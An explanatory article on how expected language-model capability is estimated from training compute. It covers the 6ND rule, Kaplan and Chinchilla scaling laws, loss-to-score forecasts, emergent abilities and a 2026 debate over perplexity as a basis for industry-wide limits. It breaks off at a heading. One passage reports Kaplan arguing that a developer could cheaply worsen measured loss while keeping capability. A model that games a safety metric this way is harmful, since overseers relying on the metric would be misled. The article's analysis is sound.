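# Expected AI capability for a given amount of training compute

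## What it means to expect a capability from an amount of compute

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to score higher on tests when developers use more computation to train them. The tendency is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it. One can use such a curve to find the expected score of a model trained with a given amount of computation, then compare it with the model's actual score. This comparison is complicated because developers often do not publish how much computation they used, and there is more than one curve to choose from.

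A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine those probabilities. In pre-training, the long first stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Loss is the average error that remains. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measures it as cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

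In post-training, which comes afterwards, the developer tunes the model on examples of instructions and good answers, and usually adds reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate well. Nearly all models that the public uses have gone through this stage. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that comes up often below, is a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Most of its questions have ten options, so blind guessing scores about 10%.

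### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training, and here it means pre-training alone unless the text states otherwise. (Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.) Almost nobody counts the operations one by one. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

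*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the 6 by counting matrix multiplications. When one token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards to calculate how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. This takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size at every layer. One gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's parameters, and the other gives the derivative with respect to the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. Together they add 4 FLOP per parameter to the original 2.

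Kaplan and colleagues used this figure of 6 FLOP per parameter per token in 2020, and it is still the convention. For example, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to pre-training and counts the later stages separately.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because DeepSeek published the inputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The gap between 671 and 37 arises because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer holds many alternative blocks of parameters ("experts"), and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Idle parameters cost no operations, so the active count is the one to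 use:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who put in all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times too much.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, describes multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that peak that training runs achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50%. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million hours of pre-training on Nvidia H800 chips. A total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over those hours is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a loose check, since DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is twice as high, but the published parameters, tokens and chip-hours are at least consistent with one another.

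The rule omits attention, the operations by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage. Attention takes more compute as passages get longer, but the textbook estimates that in a model with an internal width of about 8,000 numbers, it takes as much as everything else only at around 64,000 tokens. The omission is therefore small for ordinary pre-training. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the rule with a detailed count for three models in Meta's Llama 2 family and finds the detailed count 1.12 to 1.20 times as high. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the plausible range of the factor at 5 to 8 and uses 6.

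Much larger errors come from the inputs, because outsiders have to guess the number of parameters or tokens when a developer keeps it secret. Epoch AI labels its own estimates "confident" if it is 90% sure they are within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. People also disagree about whether the total should include post-training, experiments and other work around the main run.

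### From computation to a score

Plots of capability against compute nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by ten. One reason is that a linear axis would crowd smaller models together near zero. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On a 30-centimetre linear axis ending at 10^26 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 would be one centimetre from zero, and a model trained with 10^22 FLOP would be 0.03 millimetres from zero.

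Training budgets are better compared by their ratio than by their difference in FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in compute, with some of their trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, whether the increase is from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^24 to 10^25.

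Benchmark scores behave differently from loss because they have a floor and a ceiling. A weak model scores about what guessing would earn, and at first extra compute barely raises its score. With more compute, the model can answer more of the questions and its score rises steeply. Near the ceiling, only the hardest questions and those with faulty answer keys remain, so the score levels off. The result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found this shape in the overall scores of models at 36 different sizes, over five orders of magnitude of compute. Scores on single tasks were much more erratic.

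An S-curve is awkward to reason with, since the same increase in compute is worth many points in the middle and few at the ends. Log-odds remove the difficulty. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, 90% has +2.20 and 10% has −2.20. Applied to an S-curve that runs from 0 to 100%, this transformation gives a straight line, and a straight line has one slope. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated that slope from the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, with release period and developer held constant. In ordinary percentages, that one slope produces quite different gains:

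| Score before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after ten times the compute | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.41 | 20% | 10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.79 | 69% | 19 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.99 | 95% | 5 |

Plain log-odds will not straighten a curve that starts above 0% because of guessing or levels off below 100%. Mertens and colleagues correct the scores for guessing before transforming them, so that a raw 55% on a ten-option test becomes 50%. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit the floor and the ceiling as separate numbers.

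The slope can also be used to work out which errors in the compute estimate matter. For a model expected to score 50%, a 20% error, such as the factor of 6 introduces, shifts the expected score by less than two points. A threefold error, which Epoch AI's "confident" grade allows, shifts it by nine points. A 31-fold error shifts it by 26 points, which makes the expectation close to useless.

### The argument from a high score

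We estimate the capability expected from an amount of compute so that we can compare it with a model's actual score. If the model scores higher than expected for the compute used to train it, something besides compute must account for the difference.

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.3%. When DeepSeek-V3 appeared, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Llama had taken about eleven times as many chip-hours to train. If we use Llama as the baseline, treat chip-hours as a stand-in for compute, and apply the slope of 0.79, a model with an eleventh of Llama's compute should score about 56%, which is 20 points below DeepSeek-V3's actual score.

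The residual is the difference between the actual result and the expected one. Researchers often restate it as a compute factor, the multiple of compute that would have produced the same gain. This factor is ten raised to the power of the residual in log-odds divided by the slope. For DeepSeek-V3 in this comparison, it is about 17. Using log-odds matters because the same gain in percentage points can correspond to very different compute factors. A model that scores 60% where the curve gives 50% has done as well as if it had 3.3 times the compute, but for a model that scores 95% where the curve gives 85%, the factor is 34.

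The factor of 17 rests on a comparison with a single model, Llama 3.1. That model may have performed poorly for its compute, and in that case part of the factor reflects Meta's inefficiency. This is why it is better to use a curve fitted to many models or training runs. Even with a good curve, the subtraction only measures how much the counted compute leaves unexplained. The cause could be better algorithms or cleaner data, but it could also be compute that nobody counted, test questions that leaked into the training text, or error in the estimate.

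The argument can also become circular without anyone noticing. When a developer publishes too little for either method of counting compute, Epoch AI sometimes uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's benchmark scores. Such an estimate will put the model close to the curve however much compute it actually used, and Epoch AI warns that these estimates should not be used to study how scores relate to compute.

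Today people make the argument mainly about Chinese models, whose developers face American limits on the chips they can buy. When one of these models scores close to the leading American ones, some observers credit efficiency, while others suspect undeclared compute or copying by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says outsiders have "incorrectly taken" such advances as proof that innovation gets around the chip limits. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes the company's explanation that the advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

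Some reporting supports each of the three explanations. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese documents and describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) cites researchers who saw no evidence for the charge in that case, and some of them pointed to the model's technical innovations. On compute, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

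Whether a given model has beaten expectations depends on the baseline, the method that produces the expected figure, and three quite different ones are in use:

- **Controlled runs.** One developer trains a series of models with the same recipe and data, varies only their size and the amount of training, and fits a curve to the results, as Kaplan and colleagues did for loss.
- **The average curve.** Researchers collect the published scores of many developers' models and fit the typical score at each level of compute, as Mertens and colleagues did.
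- **The upper boundary.** Zhang and colleagues fit the score that only the top 2% of models at each level of compute exceed, which makes it an estimate of what a developer could attain with that budget.

A model that outperforms nine in ten models trained with similar compute would be well above the average curve but below the upper boundary.

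## The loss that scaling laws predict for a given compute

Before spending months and a great deal of money on one training run, a developer can estimate how good the model will be by training tens or hundreds of small models. The small models vary in the number of parameters and training tokens but share the same architecture, mix of training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and rules for adjusting the parameters. The developer measures each model's loss on text kept out of training and fits a formula to the results. The formula gives the expected loss for other combinations of parameters and tokens, including ones far larger than any the developer has tried.

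Kaplan and colleagues did this in 2020 with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For a model of the best size for its budget, their result comes to

L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. With an exponent that small, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The formula also lets loss fall towards zero as compute grows, which cannot happen, because even a perfect reader cannot always know the next word. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the trend would have to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it in their own runs.

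Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the flattening into the formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the last term is the extra loss from finite data. The team at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

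They also trained one large model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its expected loss is

1.69 + 406.4 / (70 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of that is the floor. More parameters and more data could remove only about 0.25.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and tokens

Because compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. The middle term of the formula then shrinks and the last term grows. To find the best split, substitute D = C / (6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is the condition

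α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the published constants and Chinchilla's budget, the best model has about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter, even though Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla with 20. They also estimated the best split in two other ways. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and noted which size reached the lowest loss. Both methods gave roughly equal growth in parameters and tokens, which the fitted formula did not quite match. Some of the gap comes from rounding, since a β of 0.284, which also rounds to 0.28, would give 67 tokens per parameter.

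Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) went looking for the rest of the explanation in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered about 240 of them from the positions and colours of the points in one of the paper's graphs. The published constants fitted these points badly. The published margins of error were also far too narrow: the team calculated that such precision would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The Chinchilla team later traced the bad fit to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The re-estimated constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, and for Chinchilla they give

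1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The best split for the same budget is now 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the model that DeepMind built.

A change from 1.94 to 1.97 looks trivial, but loss falls so slowly with compute that it matters a good deal. Here is the expected loss at the best split under each set of constants:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
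|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 10^25 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

Suppose a developer using DeepMind's recipe trained a model with 10^24 FLOP and reached a loss of 1.91. The published constants predict that loss for this amount of compute, but the re-estimated constants predict it only for a model trained with ten times as much. Both curves come from the same experiments, most of which used less than 10^22 FLOP, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations with either set of constants.

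### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5, which means parameters and tokens should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. Developers had followed Kaplan's estimate. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

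Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their result differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of different lengths. Porian, Wortsman, Jitsev and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the Kaplan result and then removing the differences between the two studies one at a time. They found that how the learning rate was lowered mattered little. The results differed because Kaplan and colleagues had left the model's last layer out of the compute count, had used a warm-up period (the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises) that was too long for small models, and had not tuned the training settings to each model's size. Correcting all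 three brought the exponent close to Hoffmann's.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters without the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. That table holds 39 million of the 124 million parameters in OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, but it would hold less than 1% of the parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model with the same vocabulary. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's formula to small models and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

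Both explanations trace the problem to the smallest experiments, where a choice about what to count that would be harmless in a large model changes the slope of the whole line. A developer then extrapolates that line by a factor of a thousand or more.

### What a small model costs at fixed compute

Few developers now build the model with the lowest predicted loss for their training compute. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP for each token of input or output, so a developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text. This gives a higher loss for the same training compute. The table below shows the formula's estimates of that loss, using the re-estimated constants and Chinchilla's budget throughout. The last column gives the compute that a model with the best split between parameters and training tokens would need to reach the same loss, as a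 share of the budget.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Expected loss | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.25 | 1.992 | 53% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.974 | 100% |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 1.979 | 83% |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 1.994 | 50% |
| 7 billion | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 2.031 | 17% |

The top row is close to Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat it on most tests with about the same training compute.

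Loss changes little near the optimal model size. Halving the model halves the compute needed for each answer and raises the loss by 0.005. Shrinking it to 7 billion parameters raises the loss much more, and in effect wastes more than four fifths of the training compute. Developers still train models this small. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The bottom row is less reliable than the others because Hoffmann and colleagues trained few models at such ratios of tokens to parameters, and because the formula assumes that no text is repeated.

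So the expected loss depends on more than the amount of training compute. The 7-billion-parameter model has a higher loss than the best attainable for its compute budget because its developer deliberately gave up some performance to make the model cheap to run.

### One curve for each recipe

The constants depend on the training recipe used to fit them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta ran its own small-scale experiments before training Llama 3.1 405B. From these, Meta estimated that the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was to train 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The re-estimated Chinchilla constants give about 17 for the same budget. Differences in the training text alone can change the best split between parameters and tokens. In *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), DeepSeek repeated its experiments on three datasets and found that the best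 number of parameters grew as C^0.45 on one and as C^0.58 on another.

Architecture also matters. For *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer, Miller and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2 billion parameters in many combinations of width and depth, and saved more than 4,000 snapshots during training. The split their fits recommended depended heavily on which models and snapshots they included. For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, a formula fitted to ordinary models does not determine whether N should be the 37 billion active parameters or the 671 billion total parameters.

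A more basic problem is that losses measured with different tokenizers aren't directly comparable, because loss is an average per token. Suppose one developer's tokenizer splits a document into 1,000 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. Another developer's tokenizer splits the same document into 1,200 shorter tokens. If its model predicts the document equally well, the total is still 900, but the loss is 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for this. Both developers would still have to test on the same text, since computer code, for example, is much easier to predict than prose.

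In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared recipes under controlled conditions. They took a published model recipe and a public body of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP each. Because the training text varied, they could not rank the models by loss, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At the largest budget, better data had improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. These are large shifts for a curve that people sometimes treat as fixed. But each run used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and gains at that scale may not carry over to large models.

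Within one recipe, extrapolation can work very well. OpenAI gave the best-known demonstration with GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor:

L = a × C^b + c

OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. The test text was OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The company did not publish the curve's constants a, b and c, so nobody else could use the curve to judge another model. The curve also would not have applied to a model trained with a different recipe.

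### Loss as a yardstick for capability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, but people care about what the model can do. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about how closely the two are linked, and published figures that companies had previously kept private.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it when setting shared safety limits. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 3 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Pachocki regards training on text as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman,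 endorsed the measure as the "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

The proposal came with a chart of OpenAI's own models. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, gives their loss, also called log-perplexity, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. The test text came from OpenAI's codebase, as it did for GPT-4 in 2023. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the chart. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

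The chart plots loss against date, so it does not show what loss to expect from a given amount of compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) wrote that he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the sharp fall in 2026 came from larger runs and how much from a better training recipe. Part of the fall might even be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, passes on a worry of this kind from the philosopher Toby Ord, though he doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz was unsure whether the chart corrects for that.

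Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He also published Anthropic's loss curve, but the heights of the two companies' curves cannot be compared because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, had already pointed out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit.

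Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and he used OpenAI's models to show this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
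| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. This raised the score by up to 22 points without changing the loss. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

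The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair for judging pre-training because neither is a reasoning model like o1 or o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored ten points higher. Kaplan's summary, as Faisal quotes it, is that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Four models are too few to establish that as a rule, but they do show that a finished model's capability can't be determined from its loss alone. Ranking the models by loss would put GPT-4.5 above o3, which outscored it by 12 points.

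He also argues that loss is easy to manipulate once something depends on it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he says a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. This matters less for a researcher who only wants to know what to expect of a model, at least while nobody has a reason to manipulate the loss.

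Nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Each fall in the loss of OpenAI's models came with new abilities, first fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and then results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but writes that he does not know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

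Loss and capability have also improved at different rates over time. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and he credits nearly all the company's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning models. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up to match. To explain this, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Loss would miss that difference because it measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark that lets the model write at length would pick it up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

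## Turning predicted loss into predicted benchmark scores

To forecast their next model's score on a benchmark, such as a science exam or a set of programming tasks, developers usually first predict its loss with a scaling law. They then convert that loss to an expected score using a second curve, fitted to models whose loss and score they have already measured.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three different collections of web text. Their first curve is a version of the Chinchilla formula. They assume that the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal, write M for the number of training tokens per parameter, and use C = 6ND to replace N and D with C and M:

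L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

M appears only inside the brackets, so training a small model on a lot of text raises the reducible part of the loss by a constant factor without changing the exponent.

The second curve gives the average error over a set of benchmarks, meaning the share of answers the model gets wrong:

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit, and ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss. To predict the error from compute, one puts the loss predicted by the first formula into the second.

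Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss curve to five small runs and added a sixth, with 1.4 billion parameters, for the error curve. They then predicted the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as the six runs together. The predicted average error over 17 benchmarks was within 0.05% of the actual figure for models trained on the RedPajama dataset, and within 0.14% and 2.9% for the other two datasets.

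Predictions for single benchmarks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the sensible continuation of a short passage, the predicted error was off by 26% for RedPajama and by about 80% for each of the other datasets. The prediction of the average also depended heavily on the sixth run. Without that run, the prediction for RedPajama was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%, so the smaller figure was probably due in part to luck.

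### A forecast for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta forecast the benchmark scores of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first measured small models' loss on the benchmark's correct answers, instead of on general text, and fitted a straight line between this loss and the logarithm of training compute. These models were trained with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Meta then fitted an S-curve from the loss to accuracy.

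None of the small models was good enough to reach the upper part of the S-curve, so Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. Those models had a different tokenizer and different training text, so Meta had to assume that the link between answer loss and accuracy would be the same for both sets of models. Its forecast of the 405B model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, was only slightly too low, even though that model took 3,800 times as much compute as the largest run in the first fit. However, Meta showed this result for only one benchmark.

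The open research project Marin faced the same problem with Delphi, a series of models trained with one recipe at a range of compute budgets. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* describes a preregistered forecast that came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. To predict benchmark scores from loss, Marin also had to use other developers' models, because its own smaller ones scored no better than chance.

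### How a small error in loss grows

Any error in the first step passes into the second. In the formula from Gadre and colleagues, a small error δ in the loss changes the predicted error rate by

γ × (ε − Err) × δ

The quantity in brackets is how much better the model does than one that knows nothing, so the same error in predicted loss causes a larger error in the predicted benchmark score for a better model.

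A small error in predicted loss can produce a large error in a predicted benchmark score. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of their largest model to within 0.7%, which would be 0.014 at 10^24 FLOP on the re-estimated Chinchilla curve. Lowering the loss by 0.014 from there would take about 1.8 times the compute, which adds about five points to a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro, using the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated. The losses predicted by the two sets of Chinchilla constants differ by 0.05 at the same budget, and an error of that size corresponds to almost 20 points.

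Krajewski and colleagues at Apple proposed leaving out the middle step. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), they fit the score directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and each benchmark has its own A and α. The formula produces an S-curve with only these two constants. Suppose α is 0.30, which means ten times the compute halves −ln Q, and a model trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 37%. The formula gives about 2% at 10^19 FLOP, 14% at 10^20, 61% at 10^22 and 78% at 10^23.

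The Apple team ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens. For the main test, they used 20 training tokens per parameter, fitted the curves to runs of at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times that compute. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

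In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by an average of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to compounding. On ARC Challenge, for example, one two-step curve fitted the smaller runs well but predicted the larger ones badly.

This is good evidence for the direct method over short extrapolations, but weaker evidence for a forecast like Meta's, which extrapolated hundreds of times further. The team also left out of each fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy. The curves are also specific to one mix of training text. When the team trained on ordinary web text alone, without the added code and mathematics, scores on the coding and mathematics benchmarks fell to chance, so no curve could be fitted to them.

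### Why a score can jump when loss falls smoothly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Reports of emergent abilities were unsettling because they suggested that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

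Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a task takes ten steps and the model earns credit only for getting every step right, its chance of success is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power, assuming mistakes at different steps are independent.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
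| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises its score on the task from 11% to 60%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 65% adds only about one percentage point. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with 50% accuracy per step would most likely score zero, so the developer could not tell from the score that accuracy per step was improving.

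Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this kind of scoring produces most reported jumps. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems. The share of completely correct answers rose abruptly with model size, but when they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was gradual. With more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks on which other researchers had labelled emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of the labelled cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, either an exact match with the right answer or a multiple-choice mark.

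The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that, in another part of the BIG-Bench analysis, the team set a very strict threshold for counting a case as emergent. That could have hidden some jumps, though it doesn't affect the 92%. The word "mirage" also doesn't fit every case. Someone who needs a program that runs can't use one that is nine-tenths correct, so for them the jump is real. The argument does offer a way to anticipate that jump by measuring something that changes more smoothly.

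The ten-step example may also help explain why the Apple formula works. If Q is the per-step accuracy p raised to the tenth power, then −ln Q is ten times −ln p, and −ln p is the loss on one step. So if the loss per step falls as a power of compute, −ln Q does too. Krajewski and colleagues offer no mechanism, and this explanation is at best approximate, because real mistakes are not independent and a model can sometimes correct them.

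### The trouble with multiple choice

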